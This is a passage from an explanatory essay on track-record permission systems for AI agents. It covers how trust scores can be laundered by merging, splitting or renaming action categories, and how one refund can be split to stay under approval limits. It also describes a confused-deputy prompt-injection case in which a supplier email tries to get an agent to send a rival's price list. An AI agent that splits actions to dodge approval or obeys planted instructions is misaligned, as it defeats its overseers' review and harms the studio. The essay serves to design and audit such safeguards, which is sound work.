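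Sellers soon found that Amazon's guidelines contradicted themselves on flavour. One seller quoted a passage in which Amazon said that different flavours of a product, such as chocolate and vanilla protein shakes, would still share reviews. Further down, Amazon wrote that chocolate and vanilla protein powders could not share reviews, because one flavour's reviews couldn't represent the other. By April, PPC Land was listing flavour among the differences that end sharing. Not every seller objected. One pointed out that when ten flavours of dog food have identical ratings, a buyer can't use them to tell which one dogs like.

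A bigger weakness is that Amazon decides which products can share reviews from their "variation theme", a label the seller chooses. As PPC Land explains, products listed as different flavours lose their shared reviews, but the same products listed as different patterns would keep them. Amazon tries to deter false labels by ending all sharing within a family of products if it finds that the seller has used the theme inconsistently. A seller who mislabels one new product therefore risks losing thousands of shared reviews.

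Some sellers choose an inaccurate label for innocent reasons. A toy seller quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon splits variation reviews in bid to stop misleading ratings* (2026) lists different characters as "colours" because Amazon then displays a small picture of each one. Neither the label nor the seller's honesty shows whether a review of one character is useful to someone buying another.

Amazon also limits what sellers can gain by merging products that have reviews from Vine, its programme for sending free samples to reviewers. One seller had enrolled five flavours of a new product for 30 reviews each and planned to merge them so that every flavour would show 150. Under Amazon's policy, the merged page can keep at most 30.

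These changes are unpopular with sellers whose business depends on shared reviews. If five flavours share 3,000 reviews and the newest has only 40 of its own, its page drops from 3,000 reviews to 40. Amazon had already dropped most of a plan to remove some variation themes in August 2025, after sellers protested. A company that separates an agent's merged categories could meet similar resistance from employees used to the agent acting without approval.

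### Credit histories on loan

In the United States, credit card holders can add other people to their accounts as *authorised users*. An authorised user may spend on the card but is not legally required to repay the debt. The account's history appears in both people's credit reports. According to Experian's *What Is Credit Card Piggybacking?*, this includes payments from before the user joined. A person can therefore gain years of good history in a day.

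*Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010), a Federal Reserve study, describes the trade that grew out of this, known as piggybacking. Starting in 2007, companies matched people who had poor credit histories with strangers who had good ones. The buyer typically paid between $1,000 and $2,000 per account and received neither a card nor the account number. The cardholder could earn about $200 a month.

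FICO, the best-known American credit score, traditionally gave these accounts as much weight as a person's own because of a federal rule for lenders called Regulation B. In the 1970s, women complained that lenders turned them down because credit bureaus had recorded joint accounts in their husbands' names alone. Since 1975, Regulation B has required lenders to report an account for both spouses when one is an authorised user, and to consider that history when the spouse applies for credit. But lenders generally report all authorised users without indicating which are spouses, so a score that ignored all authorised-user accounts would also ignore the history of the wives the rule was meant to help. Some scores, including VantageScore, exclude these accounts anyway.

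To estimate how much a purchased account could raise a score, Avery and colleagues used a nationally representative sample of credit records from June 2003, of which 232,467 had enough information for a score. They didn't have access to commercial scoring formulas, so they built a similar formula that ranks people from 0 to 100. One point is worth roughly five on the FICO scale. They then added an imaginary sixteen-year-old account to every record, with a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no missed payments.

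The table gives the results for several groups. "Subprime" is the lowest band of scores.

| Group | Average score before | Average gain | Share of subprime borrowers who moved to a higher band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50.0 | 6.9 | 28% |
| Two accounts or fewer | 44.6 | 19.4 | 50% |
| Oldest account under two years old | 37.9 | 22.4 | 43% |
| More than ten accounts | 53.7 | 3.5 | 19% |
| Two or more recent missed payments | 11.3 | 5.8 | 8% |

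People with short records gained most, because the added account made up much of their history. People with recent missed payments gained almost as many points as the average person, but started so low that few of them reached the next band. Similarly, in simulations for an FTC case against a company that sold piggybacking, FICO found that adding clean accounts to a low-scoring report rarely lifted the score into the 700s quickly. Inheriting a good record thus helps most when there is no existing record, as with an action that an agent has never tried.

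Avery and colleagues also rebuilt their formula without authorised-user accounts and measured how well each version separated people who went on to repay from people who fell at least 90 days behind. On a scale where 100 is perfect separation, the overall result fell only from 57.1 to 57.0. It fell from 42.7 to 40.2 for people with two accounts or fewer, but rose from 51.6 to 53.6 for people with three to five. Authorised-user accounts therefore seem to carry some real information, especially about people with the shortest records. A purchased account also helps these people most, so a scoring company can't remove the abuse without losing some useful evidence.

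However, the sample dates from 2003, before companies began selling access to accounts. The authorised users in it were presumably mostly relatives of the cardholder, and their finances were likely to be connected to the cardholder's. A stranger's account would predict much less, and the category would become less useful as more people bought access. The simulation also used an exceptionally good account to estimate the largest likely gain. Avery and colleagues had no way to tell how many people were buying access.

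Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, planned to exclude authorised users from a new version, FICO 08, but American Banker's *Fair Isaac To Keep Authorized Card Account Users In FICO 08* (2008) reports that it reversed the decision. Lenders had asked for the reversal to comply with regulations, according to American Banker's *Authorized Users Return in a FICO Scoring Update*. In older versions, joining the account of someone with a better history could raise a score by as much as 400 points, but in FICO 08 the boost is much smaller. FICO estimated at the time that more than 50 million Americans were legitimate authorised users. Experian still says that authorised users can benefit from an account's payment history and age, and still warns that some businesses charge to arrange this.

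### Several loan enquiries counted as one

Credit scoring also includes a merger that makes records more accurate. When someone applies for a loan, the lender checks their credit report, and the credit bureau logs an enquiry. Several enquiries in a short time can lower a score, because people who seek a lot of new credit at once are more likely to fall behind on payments. But a homebuyer who asks six lenders for a mortgage quote wants only one mortgage, so credit scoring can count the six enquiries as one.

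FICO scores therefore count all mortgage enquiries within 45 days as one, or within 14 days in older versions. The same rule applies to car loans and student loans, but not to credit cards, since someone who applies for six cards may well end up with six.

This merger is justified because the enquiries come from a single decision. The scoring company also sets the rule in advance for everyone, so borrowers can't choose which enquiries to combine.

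An agent's log needs a similar rule. If a payment service goes down for ten minutes and forty of the agent's payments fail, they are closer to one failure than to forty. The rule also has to cover related successes, because an operator who combines the failures but counts every success separately makes the agent look more reliable than it is.

### What carries over to agents

In these markets, people who stood to gain from a merger often helped decide what counted as similar. Bountiful asked for the variations, Amazon's sellers choose their own themes, and the buyers of credit histories sought out good ones. An operator or vendor who wants an agent promoted is in the same position, so the person who approves a merger should have nothing to gain from it and should look at examples of the actions rather than the name of the category.

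Regulation B suggests a way to check a proposed merger. The Federal Reserve Board argued that a spouse should have the "benefit or burden" of a shared account, so a husband's missed payments also go on his wife's record. People who buy access to an account get only the benefit, because they choose one with a clean record. A designer could ask whether the operator would still want the merger if the established category had a bad record. If support triage were in Draft, few operators would insist that refund offers belonged with it.

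Some inheritance passes this check. Another reason for Regulation B was that a spouse who was only an authorised user had often helped build the account's good payment history. Similarly, if a studio moves its support desk to new software and renames the category, the agent's judgement about where tickets belong stays the same. Most of the record should carry over, with a few supervised runs to check the new software. Two teams may also have set up separate categories for the same kind of ticket, and merging them would correct a mistake. Refusing all inheritance would send reliable agents back to Draft for administrative reasons, and reviewers facing many unnecessary drafts would probably pay less attention to the important ones.

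In doubtful cases, a designer can give the other category's record less weight, roughly as Fair Isaac did, by capping how much is borrowed from it instead of fully merging the categories.

The comparison with markets has limits. A shopper can read the reviews of the five-star headphones and notice that they describe a phone charger, but a permission system acts on the score automatically, so a bad merger may go unnoticed until something fails. Lenders can also spread their losses over thousands of loans, while a single unsupervised action may do irreversible harm.

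Other differences make mergers more defensible for agents. The same agent performs both the old action and the new one, so some of its strengths may carry over. Piggybacking, where the piggybacker may never have met the cardholder, is more like giving a new agent the record of an old one. A company that runs its own agent also bears the losses from many of the agent's mistakes, so it has less reason than Bountiful to inflate a record. The market cases show that people will merge records when they profit from it, but not how often the operators of agents do so.

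Agents also need to inherit a record less than new supplements or young borrowers do, because they can earn their own in Draft. If the studio refuses to merge refund offers with support triage, the extra work under Schachter's thresholds is reviewing at least twelve drafts.

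## Splitting categories to shed failures or lower the stakes

An operator who can't dilute an agent's failures in a larger category can sometimes separate them into a smaller one. Unlike merging, splitting doesn't require a second category with a good record. It also looks conscientious, since narrow categories are usually safer.

### Isolating failures

Suppose Schachter's agent has drafted 24 emails to publishers. The user approved 20 without changes and dismissed 4. The record is Beta(21, 9), so trust is 0.70 and the agent stays in Draft. The operator notices that all four dismissed drafts were among the 12 longest. If the 12 shorter emails had their own category, it would have 12 approvals and no dismissals, just enough for Auto-Execute. Long emails would be at Beta(9, 9) and drop to Restricted.

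Length might matter, but splits this clean are easy to find by chance. If length has nothing to do with success, there is a 9% chance that all four dismissals fall in the same half. The log also records other features, such as the time of day, the weekday, and whether there was an attachment. With ten features that each divide the emails in half and are unrelated to success or to one another, there is a 62% chance that at least one puts all four dismissals in the same half.

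An auditor can estimate this chance by shuffling the log. A program randomly reassigns the four dismissals among the 24 emails thousands of times and counts how often at least one feature isolates them. If that happens in 62% of the shuffles, the original split is very weak evidence that short emails are safer. The program should try every feature in the log, because the operator may not remember or admit how many they looked at.

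A simpler method is to set aside the outcomes that suggested the split and wait for new ones. If the agent fails at one in six emails regardless of length, it has only an 11% chance of handling the next 12 short emails without a failure.

The operator in this example loses something, because the agent can no longer propose long emails. Nothing is lost if the failures end up in a category the agent won't need again, such as "spring festival emails" once the festival is over. A category that holds mostly failures and gets no new actions therefore warrants closer review.

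### A new name for a bad record

After one more dismissal, project scoping would be Restricted at Beta(3, 4). If the operator then retired the category and created one called "project planning", the new record would start at Beta(1, 1) and the agent would be back in Draft. The agent would then need 12 clean drafts to reach Auto-Execute, rather than the 20 needed under the old record.

Schachter writes that leaving Restricted takes an "extended clean record", but an agent that can't propose anything has no obvious way to build one. His decay rule for idle categories still returns the agent to Draft without new evidence about two weeks after the last failure, when the uncertainty of Beta(3, 4) rises above 0.40. Renaming the category therefore only lets the agent avoid that two-week wait.

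Researchers who study reputation systems call this *whitewashing*, which Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011) define as users with poor reputations starting over. It was already common on the early internet. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) retells a news report about a woman who faked an eating disorder in an online support group. After the group threw her out, she joined other groups with new stories.

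Friedman and Resnick use a game to analyse the problem. In each round, players meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 points and the other loses 1. If both cheat, each gets 0. After each round, a fixed share of the players leave for good and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but players can change names freely, and nobody can tell a renamed player from a real newcomer.

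If names were permanent, players could cheat anyone who had misbehaved in the previous round, which would make cheating not worthwhile. When names are free, a player can cheat, take the extra point and return under a new name. Players therefore have to treat newcomers worse than veterans with good records, or cheaters would gain by changing names. In what Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", the newcomer cooperates while the veteran sometimes cheats. If a tenth of the players leave after each round, veterans have to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time. Real markets have similar customs. When strangers traded cards for the game Magic online, the one without an established reputation had to send their card first.

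The dues fall on honest newcomers, who have done nothing wrong. They get some of the loss back later by collecting dues as veterans, but not all of it. If r is the share of players who leave after each round, the average payoff per round falls from 1 to

1 − r/(2 − r)

With r at 0.1, that is about 0.95. Over an average stay of ten rounds, each player loses about half a point.

A gentler rule would be to distrust newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated. This works if nobody makes mistakes. But Friedman and Resnick assume that players occasionally cheat by accident, and in a large population someone does so in almost every round, so newcomers would nearly always be distrusted. They prove that if there are many players, mistakes are rare, and fewer than 30% of players leave each round, then no stable arrangement produces noticeably more cooperation than dues do.

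Requiring Draft for a new category resembles the distrust of newcomers in the game, except that the burden falls on the reviewer, who has to check the drafts. That burden discourages renaming a category only if the person who renames it also does the reviewing. Draft does, however, provide fresh evidence, which the players in the game don't get from newcomers' dues.

Charging for new names is another option, but a fee high enough to deter rich players keeps poor ones out. Friedman and Resnick prefer to let players commit to a single name. An intermediary issues each person one identifier for each area of activity, without revealing whose it is, and everyone distrusts players who don't use one. In a draft of the same paper, Friedman and Resnick (1999) ask how much activity one identifier should cover, such as eBay's Beanie Baby auctions, all eBay auctions or all online auctions. A broad identifier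 makes a bad reputation harder to escape, but it also lets strangers connect activities that someone wants to keep separate. Privacy is rarely a reason to separate an agent's record on project plans from its record on emails, so a designer can let failures count against the agent across many categories.

A permanent identifier can keep an action category's record attached when its name changes, but the operator of a permission system could still create a second category for the same actions. eBay similarly moved users' feedback to their new names, but anyone could still register again with a different email address. To catch a duplicate category, an auditor can apply the new category's definition to the old log. If "project planning" would have covered the past attempts at project scoping, it isn't a new kind of action.

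### Several names at once

In a *Sybil attack*, one party creates many false identities that vouch for it or for one another. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation function can prevent this. A function is *symmetric* if scores depend only on the pattern of who trusts whom, not on the participants' identities. Google's PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links between them, is symmetric.

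If an attacker copies an entire network using false identities, the fake counterpart of the most trusted member has the same position in the copy as the real member has in the original, so a symmetric function must give both the same score. *Network Economics*, a set of lecture notes by Loiseau (2016), states that the result holds even if the attacker can add only one identity.

Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that the proof concerns global scores, which are the same whoever looks at them. It also excludes functions that give everyone the same score, which nobody can manipulate but which are useless. Some asymmetric functions resist false identities by counting only the trust that flows from a participant who is already trusted. But they resist only in the sense that no false identity can outscore what the attacker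 could have achieved alone. Stannat and colleagues show that many false identities with modest scores can still together take far more from a network than the attacker put in.

The difference matters in markets where AI agents buy services. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million in total, that buyers made over 157 days through the x402 payment system. A provider can inflate a symmetric score, such as a count of its customers, by paying itself from many wallets, at the cost of the transaction fees. *Anduin* instead starts from the providers a buyer already pays and follows the money through those providers' other customers, so fake customers have to spend real money at a business the attacker doesn't own. In attacks simulated on the real payment data, manipulating the ratings seen by 813 buyers cost 20% of what those buyers spent, compared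 with 0.9% under a standard method that counts shared customers.

Cheng and Friedman's result is a useful analogy for Schachter's system but doesn't apply directly, because categories there don't vouch for one another. A formula that uses only successes and failures can't distinguish a new category from a renamed one, so the distinction has to come from something the operator can't manipulate, such as a list of categories that someone else controls. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites John Douceur's finding that, under realistic assumptions, only a central authority that vouches for identities can prevent Sybil attacks. A company can be that authority for its own action categories, which puts it in a better position than an open market.

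### Lucky promotions

An operator can also benefit from splitting without knowing which actions will fail, because small categories often have clean records by chance.

Suppose an agent fails 10% of the time at everything it does. In 200 runs it would have about 20 failures, and a clean record would be practically impossible. If the operator instead divides the same 200 runs into 20 categories of ten and promotes the agent in every category with no failures, each category has a 0.9^10, or about 0.35, chance of passing, so about 7 of the 20 will pass. The agent is no better at those 7 than at the other 13, and it will still fail 10% of the time after promotion.

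The figure of 0.35 assumes that only the first ten runs count. If any ten clean runs in a row are enough, an agent with this failure rate needs an average of 19 runs to pass, and every category will pass eventually.

The standard remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the acceptable chance of a mistake by the number of tests. With 20 categories, the usual 5% becomes 0.25%, so ruling out a failure rate of 10% takes 57 runs without a failure in each category instead of 29.

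The correction requires additional runs, and the agent also fails the longer test in more of the categories where it is good. The table shows the average number of categories that would pass on the first attempt, assuming the agent fails 1% of the time in ten categories and 10% of the time in ten others.

| Clean runs required | Good categories that pass | Bad categories that pass | Share of promotions that are mistaken |
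|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 of 10 | 3.5 of 10 | 28% |
| 29 | 7.5 of 10 | 0.5 of 10 | 6% |
| 57 | 5.6 of 10 | 0.02 of 10 | 0.4% |

With 57 runs, a bad category almost never passes, but nearly half the good ones fail. Statisticians often accept some false positives and limit their share of all positive results, called the *false discovery rate*. In the table, that share is about 6% with 29 runs. That may be acceptable for small refunds, where a company can tolerate occasional mistakes, but not for deleting customer records.

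Larger samples reduce the problem but don't remove it. The engineering blog tianpan.co calls promotion after 20 successes "a decision based on noise" and suggests, as an example, requiring an error rate below 0.5% over at least 500 operations. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would still have a 12% chance of passing. If it were tested this way in 20 categories, it would pass in two or three on average.

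An auditor can compare the number of clean categories with the number expected by chance. If the 200 runs contain 20 failures and seven of the 20 categories are clean, the log is consistent with an agent that is equally unreliable at everything. If 14 are clean, the failures are concentrated in the other six, and the agent's reliability probably does differ between categories. The auditor has to count any categories the operator created and then dropped.

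A second round of supervised runs also works, and only the categories that passed the first round need it. If the seven that passed by luck had to complete another ten clean runs, only two or three would succeed.

### One large action as several small ones

An agent can also lower the apparent stakes by splitting one action into several smaller ones. Tianpan.co describes an agent that first earns the right to issue refunds under $50, and later larger ones. Suppose an agent at the first stage owes a customer $180. It needs a person's approval to issue one $180 refund, but not to issue four $45 refunds.

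Most of Schachter's safeguards would miss a $180 refund split into four refunds of $45. If the median refund is $45, his adjustment for size would double the base stakes of the full refund but leave those of each part unchanged. After three such refunds, the system might even recognise a familiar pattern and halve the stakes of the fourth. His rule for chains of actions doesn't help either, because none of the four steps needs approval.

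Dividing the refund also inflates the track record, because one decision about one customer enters the log as four successes. At that rate, three customers would supply the twelve clean outcomes that a new category needs for Auto-Execute.

US law calls the same trick with bank deposits *structuring*. Banks must report large cash transactions, traditionally those above $10,000. Someone who wants to avoid a report might deposit $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday. A bank must add up a person's cash transactions within a business day if it knows they belong together. Dividing deposits to avoid the report is also a crime, even if the money is legal.

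The criminal offence depends on the person's purpose, which would be a poor test for an agent. A customer who returns four items on four different days may get four proper refunds of $45. Adding up the amounts is more practical because it requires no judgement about motives.

Several payment systems for agents work this way. *APEX* (2026) adds each new payment to the day's spending and blocks it if the total would exceed a daily budget. Under its current $100 budget, the first two $45 refunds would go through and the third would not. But a limit that resets every day still allows two refunds on Monday and two on Tuesday. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol, checks rolling totals for the past day, week and month, so the agent's allowance never resets all at once. It also counts pending payments, because otherwise four requests sent at the same moment might each be checked against a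 total of zero.

The order of steps matters for the same reason. The payment ledger in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) records a payment's maximum amount before the system asks the provider to issue the payment instruction. That maximum includes fees and retries, so repeated attempts at one payment can't exceed it.

A designer also has to decide which total to limit. A support agent might properly issue thirty $20 refunds in a day, so its daily limit would have to be at least $600, which would allow the four $45 refunds. A limit of $50 per order would stop the second one. For emails, the designer might limit the total number of recipients, and for data exports the total number of customer records. Some stakes have no obvious total. An agent could commit the studio to a contract through a series of emails that each look harmless, and a reviewer would have to read the whole exchange to notice.

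A spending limit on one agent is also of little use if the agent can delegate work to helpers that have their own limits. *Concordat* (2026), a framework for coordinating agents, deducts each helper's allowance from the delegating agent's budget. An early version, since fixed, accepted negative allowances, so giving a helper −$50 would have added $50 to the delegating agent's budget. *Token Budgets* (2026) uses the rules of the programming language Rust to reject any program that tries to copy a budget, so nobody can turn one $1 budget into many.

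An auditor can find past cases fairly easily by grouping refunds by order or customer and listing every group in which each refund went out without approval but the total would have needed it. A cluster of amounts just below the limit is another sign. If the log has forty refunds between $45 and $50 and only three between $50 and $55, the limit is probably affecting how the agent or its users divide refunds.

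Limits on totals will sometimes delay proper refunds, especially on busy days. The system can reduce the harm by sending refunds over the limit to a person for approval instead of refusing them.

### When a split reveals a weakness

Some splits should be allowed, because an average can hide a serious weakness. Tianpan.co describes an agent that makes errors in 1% of read operations and 15% of operations that change data. Suppose such an agent has read data 500 times with 5 errors and changed it 40 times with 6 errors. Its overall success rate is 98%. If the user dismissed every error, the combined record would be Beta(530, 23), with trust of 0.96, and the agent could change data without approval. The record for changes alone would be Beta(35, 13), with trust of 0.73, which would put changes in Draft.

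Luck is a poor explanation for this difference. If errors were equally likely in both kinds of operation, the chance of six or more of the eleven falling among the 40 changes would be about 1 in 25,000. Even if the operator had tried ten ways of dividing the log, the chance of finding a split like this would be at most 1 in 2,500, compared with 62% for the publisher emails. The operator also had reason to expect the difference in advance, since changing data can go wrong in ways that reading it can't.

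Splitting the category removes Auto-Execute from the changes but keeps it for the reads, so the user has to review only the changes.

A designer can allow splits like this one and still guard against the others by treating splits that remove a permission differently from splits that grant one. A split that removes a permission can take effect at once, even on little evidence, because a mistake leads only to some extra review. A split that grants a permission should wait for outcomes that nobody had seen when the split was proposed. Short emails to publishers would then stay in Draft until the agent had written twelve new ones that the user approved without changes.

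## Limiting what each permission lets the agent do

Even with careful rules for merging and splitting categories, some actions will end up in the wrong one. The harm this causes depends on how the system enforces the permission.

### Labels and tokens

Schachter keeps a separate record for posting status updates. Suppose an agent has earned Auto-Execute there, and the system applies a rule that status updates need no approval. The agent sends messages from an account that can write to every channel in the studio's chat and email anyone outside the studio. Before each message is sent, a classifier decides whether it is a status update. If the classifier mistakes an email telling a publisher about a delay for a status update, the email goes out without approval.

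Now suppose the agent has no account, only a token that can post text to one chat channel, #studio-updates. The classifier can make the same mistake, but the agent cannot email the publisher. At worst, news of the delay appears in a channel that colleagues read.

Under the rule, a wrong label gives the agent more power, up to everything the account can do. The token is a capability in the security sense, so what the agent can reach doesn't depend on the label.

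According to *Early Capability Architectures*, Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, while designing a computer that would run many people's programs at once. Each program had a list of capabilities, and each capability identified one object, such as a block of stored data, and the actions the program could take on it. A program could start another program and give it capabilities from its own list, with the same rights or fewer. For example, it could let the new program run a piece of code but not read it.

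One of Dennis and Van Horn's purposes was to let programmers debug a program without risking their permanent files, since a program under test probably contains mistakes. An agent trying a new kind of action needs similar confinement.

### The confused deputy

The best-known argument for capabilities comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*. It tells a "nearly true story" about a problem with a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler translates other programs into a form the machine can run.

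1. Users of the compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output.
2. Tymshare also wanted the compiler to record statistics in a file called STAT, so it gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in STAT's directory.
3. The same directory held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL.
4. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output.
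5. The operating system checked the compiler's licence, found that it covered the directory, and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

Each part worked as its programmers intended. The compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the company's licence, but it had no way to indicate which authority it was using. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy.

The obvious fixes didn't work. The compiler could have been blocked from writing debugging output to that directory, but some users might have legitimately wanted it there. It could have been blocked from using the name BILL, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare did let the compiler choose between its two sources of authority, but some programs soon needed more than two.

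The general rules for opening a file kept growing. Each new permission created security holes in programs that had been safe, and each new restriction broke legitimate programs. The last time Hardy wrote the rules down, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. A permission system could become just as complicated if its designers patched the category definitions after every mistake.

With capabilities, the compiler would hold one token for STAT, and a user who wanted debugging output would give it another token for the output file. The user in Hardy's story had no token for BILL, so they couldn't have passed one on.

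*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) explains why this works. In most systems, a program names a resource, and the system separately looks up whether the program may use it. In Hardy's story, the name came from the user and the permission from the company. The paper calls authority *ambient* when a program uses it without selecting it, as if doors had no keys and opened for approved people. A capability joins the name to the permission, so nobody can direct a program to a resource without also supplying the right to use it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities are fundamentally different from lists of who may access what, although some textbooks treat them as another way of writing such lists.

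AI agents are especially easy to confuse because they get their authority from a user but take some of their instructions from whatever they read. Tomašev and colleagues use Hardy's term "confused deputy" for an agent that holds valid credentials and misuses them because of hostile content. Suppose a supplier emails the studio and asks the agent to attach a rival's price list. If the agent has access to all the studio's files, only its judgement prevents it from sending the list. If it handles the email with tokens only for that conversation and that supplier's invoices, it can't open the price list, because the supplier's request names the file but doesn't include a token for it.

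This protection depends on giving the agent different tokens for different tasks. If it holds all its tokens at once and uses whichever fits the latest request, it can be confused again. Miller and colleagues similarly warn against trying every key on a ring until one opens the door. *AGENTCAP* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions, ties each token to one session and one declared purpose. Software outside the language model should choose the tokens for each task, since hostile text could influence the model's choice.

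### Least authority and delegation

The principle of least authority, or least privilege, is that each program should have only the rights it needs for its task. On an ordinary computer, programs usually run with all the rights of the user's account. Miller and colleagues argue that least authority requires separate rights for each running program and for each resource, down to individual files. For an agent, this means issuing tokens that each cover one run of one task, instead of giving it a permanent account.

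An agent that divides its work among other agents should pass on fewer permissions than it has. *CAPMAS* (2026) describes how standard identity tokens prevent this. Nobody can alter such a token after the issuer signs it, so the agent has to pass on the token with all its permissions unless the issuer provides a replacement. A second agent asked to look at project files could then also read personnel records.

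*CAPMAS* uses *macaroons*, which are tokens that any holder can narrow. The issuer creates a signature from a secret key, and each added restriction produces a new signature from the previous one:

first signature = HMAC(secret, token's identifier)

second signature = HMAC(first signature, "project files only")

HMAC is a function that combines a key and a message into a code that nobody can practically reverse. The first agent passes on only the second signature. Its helper can use that to add another restriction, such as "read only", but can't recover the first signature, which it would need to remove the limit to project files. The issuer still has the secret, so it can recompute the whole chain and check that nobody has tampered with it. Tomašev and colleagues propose similar tokens, such as one that allows only reading, and only from a single project's folder.

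*AGENTCAP* requires a delegated token to keep the same action and resource as its parent. The token can't allow more calls or last longer than its parent, and it must allow fewer further delegations, which guarantees that every chain of delegation ends. An agent therefore can't turn a token for a whole shared drive into one for a single folder, so the issuer has to make the original token narrow enough.

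### From a category to a token

Suppose an agent has drafted 60 status updates and the user approved them all without changes. The record is Beta(61, 1), with trust of 0.98 and uncertainty of 0.03, which is easily enough for Auto-Execute. But 57 of the logged updates went to #studio-updates and only three to #art-team. A designer could turn the category into a token that grants only what the record covers.

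| Part of the token | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Post plain text | No update in the log had an attachment |
| Resource | #studio-updates | 57 of the 60 updates went there |
| Number of uses | Four a day | The agent never posted more than four in a day |
| Expiry | End of the working day | The operator can stop the agent by not renewing the token |
| Delegation | None | The agent posted every update itself |

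Posts to #art-team would stay in Draft until they had a longer record of their own.

The agent must include the token with each request to post. A gateway, software between the agent and the chat service, checks that the token is genuine and unexpired, has uses left, and matches the requested action and channel. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) requires the tools behind the gateway to work through capabilities too, since a chat tool with full access to the studio's account could do more than the agent's token allows.

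If the classifier mistook an email to a publisher for a status update, the gateway would refuse to send it. It would also refuse a post with a salary spreadsheet attached. But it would accept the same salaries pasted in as text, or an update with the wrong deadline, because the token limits only where and how the agent can post. Even if every label were wrong, the agent could post at most four bad messages a day to one channel.

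A token also makes it harder to launder trust by merging categories. If the operator merged project scoping with support triage, the combined record would qualify for Auto-Execute, but a token for moving tickets between queues wouldn't let the agent create a project plan. Someone would have to issue another token for project plans, and a reviewer could then ask for the agent's record on scoping. That safeguard disappears if the system automatically issues tokens for everything in a promoted category.

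Several designs from 2026 issue narrow tokens. *L3M* (2026) shows the model only the tools that its tokens cover. It requires review for irreversible actions unless a token has limited their reach in advance. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) never gives the model credentials for a database or payment service. The model only proposes actions, and each token authorises a single proposal up to a maximum cost. The agent can no longer carry out the original action if relevant circumstances change before it uses the token.

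The operator also needs a way to withdraw tokens when an agent's record gets worse. Miller and colleagues describe a simple way to do this with capabilities, first published in 1974. The holder gets access to a forwarder that passes requests to the resource, rather than direct access to the resource itself. The owner can disconnect the forwarder at any time, which also cuts off anyone with whom the holder has shared it. Some researchers believed that capabilities couldn't be withdrawn because nobody else can remove one from its holder, but disconnecting the forwarder makes removal unnecessary.

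Actions already waiting to run need a separate check. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent whose order is queued when new evidence lowers its trading limit. Each change to the agent's authority gets a new version number. If the system approved the order under version 41 and the current version is 42, it rejects the order and has to decide again under the new limit.

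### What tokens leave undecided

A token is not evidence that the agent deserves it. *AGENTCAP* records the agent's trust score in each token when it is issued. If an operator pooled Schachter's four sample categories, a token for project scoping would contain the laundered score of 0.92. The issuer's signature would prove only that nobody had changed the score after the token was issued.

Deciding how much each token covers is as difficult as choosing categories. *SafeHarness* (2026) sorts tools into five levels of risk and issues a token for each tool the agent may use. Each token expires and allows a limited number of calls, but a token for an email tool still covers messages with very different stakes. Miller and colleagues give an older example of a permission that is too broad. Some versions of Unix have a setting, confusingly also called a capability, that lets a program change the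 owner of any file on the machine.

Very narrow tokens have drawbacks too, because the agent needs new ones more often. If a person approves each request, this brings back the approval prompts that the track record was supposed to reduce. If software issues the tokens, it has to determine what each task requires. *CAPMAS* does this with a trained model that turns ordinary language into access rules. That model can misinterpret a request, just as a classifier can mislabel an action, but the resulting token can never grant more access than the one it came from.

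A narrow token can also serve different purposes. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of security research on AI agents, points out that an agent with permission to read email could use it to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links. A token limited to a single conversation would reduce the danger but couldn't distinguish between the two uses.

A token's reach can grow even if the token doesn't change. If someone adds outside contractors to #studio-updates, the agent's posts have a new audience, but its record comes entirely from posts that only colleagues could read. When outsiders join the channel, the system should therefore suspend the token until someone has reviewed it.

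### Chains of permitted actions

Actions that are harmless separately can combine into something nobody would have approved. Suppose the agent may read the studio's sales figures and post to the channel that now includes contractors. If it quoted the figures in a weekly update there, it would disclose them to outsiders, even though it had permission for both steps.

Schachter's weakest-step rule catches some of these combinations by sending a whole chain to the user if any step needs approval. His example begins when a new publisher signs a contract.

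| Step | Trust | Permission alone |
|---|---|---|
| Send a welcome email | 0.91 | Auto-Execute |
| Create a project folder and tasks | 0.52 | Draft |
| Schedule a first meeting | 0.61 | Draft |
| Post the news in the team channel | 0.89 | Auto-Execute |

Two of the four steps are in Draft, so all four wait in the user's inbox as a single item until the user approves it. This prevents the agent from welcoming a publisher to a project that the user then decides not to set up. The user also sees the whole plan, which makes an unwanted combination of steps easier to notice.

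As with the split refund, the rule has no effect when every step qualifies for Auto-Execute, which may be true of reading the sales figures and posting the update. It also covers only steps that the system identifies as part of the same chain. If the agent read the figures on Monday and wrote the update on Thursday as a separate task, there would be no chain to review.

It also ignores how small risks add up. If the agent sent the welcome email and posted the news as a two-step chain, both steps would meet the trust threshold of 0.85. But if their failures were independent, the chance that both succeeded would be only 0.91 × 0.89, or 0.81. A chain of ten independent steps, each with trust of 0.95, would fully succeed only 60% of the time. A designer could multiply the scores and apply the threshold to the result, though this would be too pessimistic for steps that tend to succeed or fail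 together.

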